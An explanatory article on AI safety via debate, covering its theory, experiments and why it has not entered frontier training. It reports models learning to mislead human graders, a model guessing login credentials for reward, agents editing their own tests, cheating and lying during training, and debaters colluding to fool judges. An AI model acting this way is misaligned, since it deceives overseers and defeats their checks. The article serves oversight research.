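# Why AI safety via debate has not entered frontier model training

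## What does it mean to train a model by debate?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train an AI model on questions whose answers its supervisor cannot check directly. Two copies of the model argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them.

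The judge usually knows less than the debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses before a jury, where a juror who could never have worked out the answer may still be able to tell which expert has the better case.

### How an answer becomes a reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adapt it in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Debate is one way of producing the reward, and three others are in common use.

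In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is predicted to be 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. The main model then trains to increase its scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

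Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotators with a language model. The term comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a grading model reads two answers and a written principle and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers can train a reward model on these choices, as before, or use the grader's verdict directly as the reward. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is worse for training, because noise tends to average out over many examples, whereas a consistent error is rewarded every time the model triggers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, also warns that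 a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort the training objective.

In the third method, a program checks the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it earns a reward of 1 for a final answer of 77 and 0 for anything else. If it is asked to write a function, the program runs the function against tests. RLVR produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, but it needs something to check the answer against. Researchers call tasks without such a check, such as judging a research plan or writing well, fuzzy tasks.

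RLHF and RLAIF do work on fuzzy tasks, but their graders make mistakes. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. A model couldn't do this if the grader recognised every wrong answer. As the model becomes more capable than its grader, the grader misses more wrong answers, and each one gets the same reward as a right answer.

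Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments. People had three minutes to check each answer. After training, they approved of the model's answers 6 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. A programming task showed the same pattern, with a rise of 18.3 points. These evaluators had the passage in front of them and lacked time more than knowledge, and the models were weak by current standards, so the figures don't show how large the effect is today. The mechanism, however, doesn't depend on time limits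 or weak models. Lambert gives an example from a released product. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful".

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues distinguished tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person cannot perform but can judge, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. There are also tasks whose results a person cannot judge unaided, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection might be wrong or misleading, so somebody has to be able to answer it, and then to challenge the answer. This exchange becomes a debate when it continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

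In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the original design, reads the whole exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents improve through self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to master Go.

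"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. Each speaker picks the single line of argument that matters most instead of listing every consideration for and against the two places, so a debate can be short even when the full case is enormous.

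Training by debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as persuasively as they can. In this version of the game, neither agent has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. "AI safety via debate" also expresses the hopes that self-play would settle into this honest equilibrium and that the resulting model would be about as capable as one trained without the safety measure.

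They treated all of this as open to experiment, and the blog post lists ways debate could fail. Human judges may be unable to follow even a simplified dispute, or may believe whatever they already want to believe. Self-play is not guaranteed to reach the best strategy. Debate also takes more computation than training a model to answer directly, so it could lose out to less safe methods that need less computation. Because human time is scarce, the paper proposes collecting human verdicts on some debates and training a model to predict the rest, as in RLHF.

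### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the human judge is replaced by a program that is fast in the technical sense that its running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. The analogy concerns how hard a question such a judge can settle.

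The judge alone can settle problems in the class P, which can be solved quickly. If one powerful agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, as with a completed sudoku. If an opponent may then reply once, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an answer that no objection defeats?" Each further round adds another layer of reply to the questions it can settle. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of turns. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

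The paper's example of counting primes shows how the judge can settle a question with much less work than a direct check. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2^20, or about a million. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a false one. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done a little addition and one primality test, while a direct check would have needed about a million tests. Alice will lose with a false total if Bob plays his best, so she does best by giving the true one.

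The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that never errs on the final step. Irving and colleagues say they mean it as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result also depends on Bob always being able to find the false half. That condition fails for an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate.

### The digit experiment

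Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so "AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to guess a digit from a handful of its non-black pixels, picked at random. The two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated as more likely. Neither player could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose to reveal the most misleading ones.

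| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its claim | Honest wins, both claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels and fixed claims, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of test images, compared with 59.4% accuracy when it saw six random pixels. The scoring favored the liar, who played a separate game for each of the nine possible false digits and won the image if any one of them succeeded. Making both players commit to a digit at the start accounts for much of the gain, because a liar who can switch from "6" to "8" halfway through is much harder to refute.

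The experiment is weak evidence about training because the players learned nothing. A search procedure chose their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations per turn, with full access to the judge. The result therefore approximates what ideal debaters would do, but doesn't show whether training could produce them. The experiment also doesn't test how a judge handles false statements, because the players could only reveal real pixels. And because the baseline was random pixels, the gain could have come from the opposition between the players or simply from players who could see the image choosing informative pixels. Later experiments separate these explanations by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge unopposed.

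### One training step, with numbers

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of the game to language models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge whose weights stayed fixed.

The model receives a competition mathematics problem and, as the proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, under a different prompt, then acts as the critic and writes a short objection to the solution. Each role may reason before writing, but neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the objection, and votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text, the researchers sample eight votes and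 average them.

Suppose six of the eight votes favour the proposer. The proposer's reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic's is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is, strictly speaking, constant-sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward, which gives +0.25 and −0.25 here, makes the game zero-sum without changing the incentives.

Common reinforcement-learning algorithms judge each output by comparing its reward with those of the alternatives. Kenton and colleagues therefore hold the debate fixed up to some point and sample several continuations from there. If another objection to the same solution had left the proposer with only three of the eight votes, that objection would have earned a reward of 0.625, and the update would make the model more likely to raise similar objections. For the proposer, the update favours a solution that keeps all eight votes after an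 objection over one that keeps six. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic, and both halves update the same weights.

The answer key plays no part in these rewards. A proposer with a wrong answer and six votes still receives a reward of 0.75. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could consult the key afterwards and see what the training had done. They can measure proposer accuracy, which is how often the trained model answers correctly, and judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the known right answer. Judge accuracy can be misleading. If a proposer solves 95 problems out of 100, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. For this reason Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts that carry no information.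 Reward hacking shows up as a reward that climbs while proposer accuracy stalls or falls and the judge's verdicts get worse. When the grader is a judge, researchers also call this judge hacking. The critic is as capable of it as the proposer, because it only has to convince the judge that a false objection is fatal.

Most of this apparatus is needed only during training. Irving and colleagues noted that the system can stop at test time once the agents have stated their answers. In the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response, so the user would never see a debate or wait for one. They also accept that the critic may lie, likening it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt, since its job is to put the proposer's solution under pressure. This is a retreat from the 2018 hope that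 both sides would end up honest, because only the answer that the developer keeps has to be honest.

### Other things that go by the name of debate

In inference-time debate, models hold the same exchange when a user asks a question, and no model's weights change. This adds computation to every debated answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a use for it in AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to contain models that may already be misaligned. But two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton would first train the models by debate, then run full debates in deployment only some of the time.

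In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N outputs and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, this selects for whatever the judge scores highly, but it takes much less compute, so some experiments use it as a stand-in for training. According to Lambert, it also changes a model's behaviour much less than reinforcement learning does, which makes it a weaker test of whether a judge's scores stay reliable under optimisation.

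"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different method, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and often vote on the result. The aim is to reach a better answer by pooling effort, and the method doesn't require a weaker judge or a winner. Some researchers do train models for this. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a way to prepare a single model to weigh conflicting answers in such discussions, but it rewards single-agent reasoning with +1 or −1 according to whether the final answer is correct. This is a form of RLVR, since the reward depends on an answer key. The defining feature of Irving and colleagues' 2018 method is that a judge's verdict on the argument sets the reward. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its models debate, or even that they train on debates, without having used that method.

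## Is debate really absent from frontier training, and what is used instead?

Anthropic's published account of how it trains its Claude models mentions human preferences, a written constitution, grading models and automatic checks, but not debate. The account leaves out a lot, so Anthropic may use debate without having disclosed it.

### What Anthropic discloses

A system card reports a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, was published on 1 September and covers the training process in about a page, most of it on data. On post-training, Anthropic writes only that it aimed for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, a public document about how the model should behave. It also says that it engages crowd workers for safety testing and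 "preference selection" (choosing between answers). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or models.

Later in the card, Anthropic reviews its training runs for misbehaviour, including grader awareness, in which the model reasons about what will score its work although the prompt never mentioned a grader. Anthropic notes that the grader may be a language model or a deterministic reward, meaning a fixed rule such as a set of tests. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model showed this awareness in most of the long coding episodes. In the environments meant to teach it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% by the end. Neither this review nor the page on training mentions a debate, a trained opponent or a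 critic.

The next version doesn't seem to change this. Anthropic released it on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the commentator thezvi reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* no meaningful differences between the new card's training section and the earlier ones.

Some of what Anthropic describes superficially resembles debate. In its behavioural audit, an investigator model sets up a scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations on each model. The roles are similar to those in a debate, but the investigator never argues that an answer is wrong, and the scores are used to evaluate the model. Anthropic states that, except where it marks otherwise, its alignment evaluations don't share tooling, prompts or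 detailed scenario designs with training. During training, Anthropic also has Claude Opus 4.8 read training episodes and flag cheating or lying, but it presents this as monitoring, and no second model disputes what Opus 4.8 finds.

### How the documented rewards work

Developers can also use the programmatic checks of RLVR on agents, which are models that work through many steps on a computer. If the task is to move last year's invoices into a new folder, a program can check afterwards whether the invoices are there. It won't check how they got there unless developers include a test for that too.

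Anthropic reports a failure of this sort from the training of Mythos 5.1. In a small fraction of tasks, the model had to operate a computer that opened on a login screen, and the prompt gave it no suitable credentials. Training favoured attempts that guessed common ones such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in environments that had not shown the problem during training, and every model tried to obtain credentials in every task. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic withdrew these from future runs until it could improve them. Anthropic doesn't specify whether programs or models scored the tasks. Either kind of grader could have rewarded the guessing if it checked only whether the task was completed.

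The flaws had survived Anthropic's own adversarial testing, partly because the company had used older, weaker models that couldn't find the hacks. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more hacks when given much more computation and better prompts. Kenton and colleagues would like debate to help with the same problem. Their example is a coding agent that edits the tests it is supposed to pass. The test results would look fine, but a critic that had seen the agent's actions could tell the judge about the edits.

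Human preferences can reward qualities that a program can't test, such as tone or tact. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that expert labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them separately from the training run. By the time a label is ready, the model may no longer write answers like the one the expert saw. Length is another difficulty. Kenton and colleagues note that one attempt at an agentic task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens.

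Constitutional AI uses a model for much of this work. In the original 2022 version, the comparison of answers against written principles was the second stage. In the first, the model drafted an answer, criticised the draft using a principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. This stage includes criticism, but the model criticises its own draft, no judge decides whether the criticism is right, and the model is not rewarded for good criticism. The 2026 card names the constitution as the target of post-training but doesn't describe how Anthropic uses it there, so the procedure may have changed considerably since 2022.

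A grader that applies principles also has its own biases. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. This bias would mostly cancel out if the grader compared two answers it was told came from Claude, but it would matter more if the grader had to decide whether a single answer was good enough to reward.

Rubric grading replaces general principles with a checklist for the particular task. Suppose a user asks for a plan to test whether a reading app helps pupils. An expert might write this rubric:

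- includes a comparison group: 3 points
- assigns pupils to groups at random, or justifies another method: 3 points
- fixes the main outcome before collecting data: 2 points
- gives a sample size and a reason for it: 2 points

A grading model checks the plan against each item. A plan that meets all of them except random assignment scores 7 out of 10, for a reward of 0.7. Answering four narrow questions instead of one vague one makes the grader's errors easier to find. Grading still requires judgement, and the grader may award the two points for sample size even if the plan justifies it badly. Anything the rubric leaves out has no effect on the reward, so the plan would still score 0.7 if it exposed pupils' medical records.

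A critic in a debate could object to the medical records because it chooses its objection after reading the plan. Whoever writes a rubric has to foresee the objections or add them later. For alignment research that is hard to measure, *Alignment is not solved* suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it, and refining it until it is hard enough to hack. People would then do the critic's job, adding objections between rounds of optimisation. According to Elasky and colleagues, methods that try to make model grading more reliable often bring human experts back in to design rubrics and select data. They cite a 2025 report by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

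### A model grades a research idea

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Benchmarks can measure whether a method reduces sycophancy, but whether the idea behind it is new is a matter of judgement that no program can check. In two extra runs, the researchers used a language model to grade novelty and accepted a method only if the model rated it novel enough.

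The winning method's novelty score rose as intended, from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. Ideas from human researchers scored 36 and 41 respectively. The agents may have become more original, or they may have found old ideas that the judge didn't recognise. Either would raise the scores, so the scores alone can't show which happened. An opponent with access to the literature could have named any earlier paper that used the same method, and the judge could then have read it. The novelty rating only filtered proposals and didn't update the agents' weights, but a developer who wanted to reward originality would need a similar judgement.

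### What silence can show

Developers of closed models don't publish most of what an outsider would need to reconstruct their training. *Behold Mythos!*, deeplearning.ai's account of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. System cards mainly report evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, describes its contents as tests carried out before deployment. Some omissions are deliberate. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the alignment section for the Fable 5.1 card, its instructions included the sentence "We don't want to disclose competitively sensitive information". Such information would presumably include a reward method that worked better than those of its competitors.

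A developer's failure to mention debate is stronger evidence that it doesn't use debate if developers that use it would be likely to say so. Suppose half of the developers that use debate would mention it, and no developer falsely claims to use it. Finding no mention then halves the odds that a given developer uses debate. If only one in ten would mention it, the odds fall by a tenth.

The page on training in the Fable 5.1 card is probably closer to the second case. It doesn't name a reinforcement-learning algorithm or describe a single grader, although the model must have trained with both. The later review of training episodes doesn't mention debate either, which is somewhat stronger evidence that debate wasn't used. The review describes in detail how the model cheats, lies about its work and misuses credentials in pursuit of reward. A critic trained to convince a judge would have its own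 ways of cheating, and this review would be a natural place to discuss them. But Anthropic doesn't claim to list every environment or grader, so it could have left out a small debate component without contradicting anything it published.

A laboratory's published research doesn't necessarily describe how it trains its products. Chen and colleagues did their work in an Anthropic fellowship programme and published it on the company's alignment blog, but their results don't show how Anthropic trains Claude. Most of the models they trained were small open ones made by other organisations, and each method got about 30 minutes on one processor. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that Google DeepMind can train a Gemini model by debate on competition mathematics, but they don't claim that Google has released a model trained this way. Critics that help human graders find errors, such as OpenAI's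 CriticGPT, are evidence of debate training only if a judge's verdict on the dispute sets the reward.

### How debate researchers describe its status

Kenton and colleagues describe debate as a method for future training. Their best guess is that developers will use current AI systems to provide the reward for the next generation. Even in coding, they think tests miss some things, such as whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code, so they expect model judges to become "an increasingly important aspect of frontier RL training". People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of grading answers themselves.

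This forecast about model judges could come true without debate. A developer can have a single judge grade answers against a rubric, with no opposing debater, which is simpler and cheaper. Kenton and colleagues argue that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it, and they propose debate for that purpose. Whether developers need debate depends partly on how it performs in measured comparisons with simpler graders.

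Elasky and colleagues, who work outside the large developers, also describe debate as an alternative to current practice. They say that post-training for fuzzy tasks relies substantially on human expert labels and ratings by language models, and that experiments on debate have had mixed results. They tested whether debate would give more accurate reward labels, but did not train a model on those labels. They used programming and logic puzzles so that they could check the labels, and they call the extension to fuzzy tasks a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for a similar reason. Both groups therefore tested debate on tasks where a program can already supply the reward, which are the tasks where developers need debate least.

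Neither group would necessarily know what every developer does. If Google used debate for its released models, Kenton and colleagues would have had good reason to mention it, since it would be the best advertisement for their method. But their employer might not have let them.

Anthropic's account of training Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't mention debate, and neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues report that any developer has trained a released frontier model on a judge's verdict on a debate. The evidence is most direct for Anthropic. For Google, it comes from what the company's own debate researchers write, and for OpenAI and the open-weight developers, it comes from Elasky and colleagues' general description of post-training. A developer may have used debate without it appearing in these sources.

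## What became of debate research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute?

A few people have done most of the research on training by debate, and the work has moved between institutions as they changed jobs. The reasons they gave for moving mostly concern employers, policy or family. The only line of work that clearly stopped because of a problem with debate itself was one at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020.

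| Period | Institution | Work on debate | Stated reason for stopping or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | OpenAI | The proposal, then debates between people | Dishonest debaters found a strategy that nobody could block |
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI | A new alignment team favours other methods | The team's leaders resigned |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic and New York University | Debates between people, then training runs with Claude 2 | None given |
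| 2023–2026 | Google DeepMind | Theory, tests of judges, then training | Still under way |
| 2025–2026 | UK AI Security Institute | A research agenda and grants to outsiders | The chief scientist left for family reasons |
| 2026 | Resolution, Arcadia Alignment | Theory and small experiments | Still under way |

### OpenAI: from the proposal to Superalignment

When Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, Paul Christiano was already designing schemes in which a model would use written reasoning to split a hard question into easier ones, Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The language models of the time could not do this. Christiano and Alec Radford had tried RLHF on language that summer, and it hadn't worked. Irving credits AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with giving the group the confidence to continue. AlphaGo combined learned intuition about good moves with a search through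 possible games, and it played better than any human. After its success, an alignment method built on written reasoning no longer looked too slow to compete.

When Irving and colleagues published the proposal in May 2018, they planned to move from handwritten digits to harder images and then to natural language. They also wanted to try questions about values, where a judge's biases might decide the result. They first built a website where two people argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the picture, the debaters may lie, and each can reveal one pixel. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win. The players usually had to limit how often the judge could ask for information, because it is hard to invent a detailed lie on the spot. This makes the result less encouraging, since a capable model might find lying much easier.

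The next experiments also used people in every role. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran them in 2019 and 2020. Two people argued over the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen the problem. When Barnes found a way for the dishonest debater to win unfairly, she changed the rules to prevent it and ran more debates. This worked for several rounds, but then dishonest debaters began to win with obfuscated arguments, in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say that the argument was probably wrong somewhere, but the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. According to Irving, the project got stuck on this problem.

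In 2026 Irving said that the problem still had no good solution, and that he had not fully understood it himself until a couple of years earlier. But he doesn't think this is a reason to prefer the alternatives. Constitutional AI also relies on a model to explain what is wrong with an answer, so he expects it to run into the same difficulty once people can no longer check the result. Developers can use it today because they mostly apply it to answers that people can still judge.

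Irving and Dario Amodei, two of the proposal's three authors, also disagreed about how much supervision future models would need. By Irving's account, Amodei thought in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would continue to behave well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a sharp change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that situation. If Amodei was right, developers would have less need for debate, which is meant to supervise answers that people can't check directly.

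The group then dispersed. Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano left the same year and started the Alignment Research Center, which works mostly on theory. Barnes later founded METR, which measures what AI models can do. By 2022 at the latest, Irving was at Google DeepMind. In the interview, he doesn't explain why he left OpenAI or say that the company cancelled the debate project. OpenAI may have decided against continuing the project, or there may have been nobody left to lead it.

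OpenAI returned to the supervision problem in July 2023, when it formed the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They started from much the same premise as the debate proposal. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that they wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They aimed to build an automated researcher, about as capable as a person, that could work on alignment. The team's best-known study, published that December, was on weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one and tested whether it became more accurate than its teacher. They hoped that a strong model already has the right answer and needs only a rough indication of what its supervisor wants. If so, nobody would have to argue for the answer.

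OpenAI researchers also trained models to write critiques that help people find mistakes. This work had begun before the Superalignment team existed and led to CriticGPT in June 2024. It used a critic, as debate does, but the answer's author could not reply.

By then OpenAI had closed the team. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team launched. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. This suggests that debate, which was known to need extra computation, would have had difficulty getting it. But Leike was complaining about the company's priorities in general, so his account doesn't show that OpenAI had considered debate and rejected it.

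### Anthropic: a revised agenda and one progress update

Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which had its own debate agenda before he arrived. Sam Bowman, who worked at both New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, presented it in a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted a reliable way to get true answers from language models to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which drugs might treat a new disease. A tentative answer that might be wrong would be of little use, so he cared more that the method's answers were correct than that it answered every question.

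Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a colleague at Anthropic, changed the 2018 design so that the debaters talk freely and the judge considers the whole conversation. In the original, the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim. In the new version, the judge also practices telling good arguments from bad ones by training on questions with known answers, and may leave a debate undecided.

The last change was partly a response to obfuscated arguments. A liar can no longer win just because the honest side failed to find the mistake. But the honest side can't win such a debate either, and when the judge remains at 50%, neither debater receives a reward to learn from. Bowman acknowledged that his method also won't reach an answer if the simplest good argument for it is too complex for any human judge. "AI safety via debate" (2018) had aimed at exactly these questions, with a procedure that never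 required the judge to read the full argument. Bowman thought that version still had theoretical problems to solve before anyone could build it.

For their part of the collaboration, Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein at NYU ran debates between people, because until early 2023 language models could barely do the task. They hired members of the university's debating team, who worked several hours a week for several months. The debaters had read a long story that the judge had not, so the judge relied on the passages they quoted.

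If a debate under that arrangement runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read it. Rein therefore led the creation of GPQA, a harder set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People with doctoral-level training wrote questions that specialists in the subject could answer, but that experts in other fields usually got wrong even after searching online for half an hour or more. GPQA was meant for debates in which the judge needed the debaters' help. It later became a standard test of frontier models' scientific knowledge, so one product of debate research did reach the developers, though as a benchmark and not as a training method.

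At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan led the experiments with models and described them in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. He wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2, then the company's best, were good enough for debate research. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had ignored what their opponents wrote and failed to stay coherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan avoided these problems by having each side write a single opening statement without seeing the other's. He first tested the setup without training, then trained the debaters, and finally trained the debaters and the judge together. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, and he concluded that the method showed promise "in a simple and constrained setting".

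He thought the main bottleneck was a shortage of suitable tasks. He also wanted human judges, and a test of whether debate still works when the debaters deliberately try to defeat it. In early 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, including Radhakrishnan and Bowman, published a larger study of debates between models. After that, Anthropic's public alignment research concentrated on other methods. It built agents that audit new models for bad behaviour, and it has tested whether Claude can do alignment research. Leike thinks the task is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it. He considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly.

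There is no known public explanation for the change, but the published record suggests a few possibilities. The 2023 models couldn't sustain an exchange, and Irving said in 2026 that models still become less accurate after a few turns. Leike has said that Anthropic is doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't yet really superhuman. Debate is designed for supervisors who can't keep up with the model, so a company that thinks it can still mostly keep up has less reason to use it now. If Amodei, the company's chief executive, still held the view that Irving attributes to him, he would expect good behaviour to carry over to stronger models without debate. None of this shows that Anthropic considered debate and rejected it. The researchers may just have found other projects more urgent.

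### Google DeepMind: from theory to training

Irving's doubts about generalisation grew at DeepMind. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that the company trained mainly to answer factual questions without saying anything offensive. When the team added poetry to its training, Sparrow still refused to be racist when answering questions, but it readily wrote racist poems. Irving concluded that good behaviour in one area might not carry over to another, and he thinks people at the developers still rely too much on it carrying over. He accepts that models stronger than Sparrow generalise better, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it.

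The 2018 theoretical result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In late 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses vastly more. In 2024 a team including Zachary Kenton tested whether debates helped weak language models judge the answers of stronger ones, but neither project trained the debaters to win.

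Brown-Cohen and Kenton turned to training in 2026, as members of DeepMind's Amplified Oversight Team. Kenton and colleagues say they mainly aim to produce a well-aligned model for a given task, whereas some earlier researchers had studied only inference-time debate. Bowman hoped to learn things that no person could otherwise find out, but they are more concerned with mistakes in the reward, because a model that is rewarded for bad behavior by mistake may acquire habits that spread. In their example, a coding agent that is rewarded often enough for editing its own tests might learn that the ends justify the means in other work too. They would use debate wherever a language model supplies the reward, rather than mainly for training on special datasets about honesty or deception.

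This makes debate relevant to models that developers are training now. It also means debate has to compete with every other way of correcting a reward, including better tests and stronger graders, as well as with methods for supervising superhuman systems. The team plans to extend the work to fuzzy tasks and to reduce the critic's attempts to hack the judge. For fuzzy tasks, they suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training.

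### The UK AI Security Institute: an agenda for other people's models

Irving moved from DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks, and became its chief scientist. He said in a press profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, that after eight years in industry he had concluded that developers can't easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they want to. He told 80,000 Hours that the main attraction of AISI was the chance to influence policy.

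UK AISI's new alignment team made debate one of its first research agendas. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) sets out what researchers would have to show before a company could rely on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The gaps in this safety case became a list of problems for other researchers, and UK AISI promised to "dramatically scale up" research on debate relevant to superintelligence.

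In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of the AISI team described the developers' default as training models on tasks where they can verify the answer, then using them on tasks where they can't and hoping for the best. AISI could point out this problem, but it doesn't train frontier models. To change how they are trained, it had to persuade the companies or pay someone else to produce convincing evidence.

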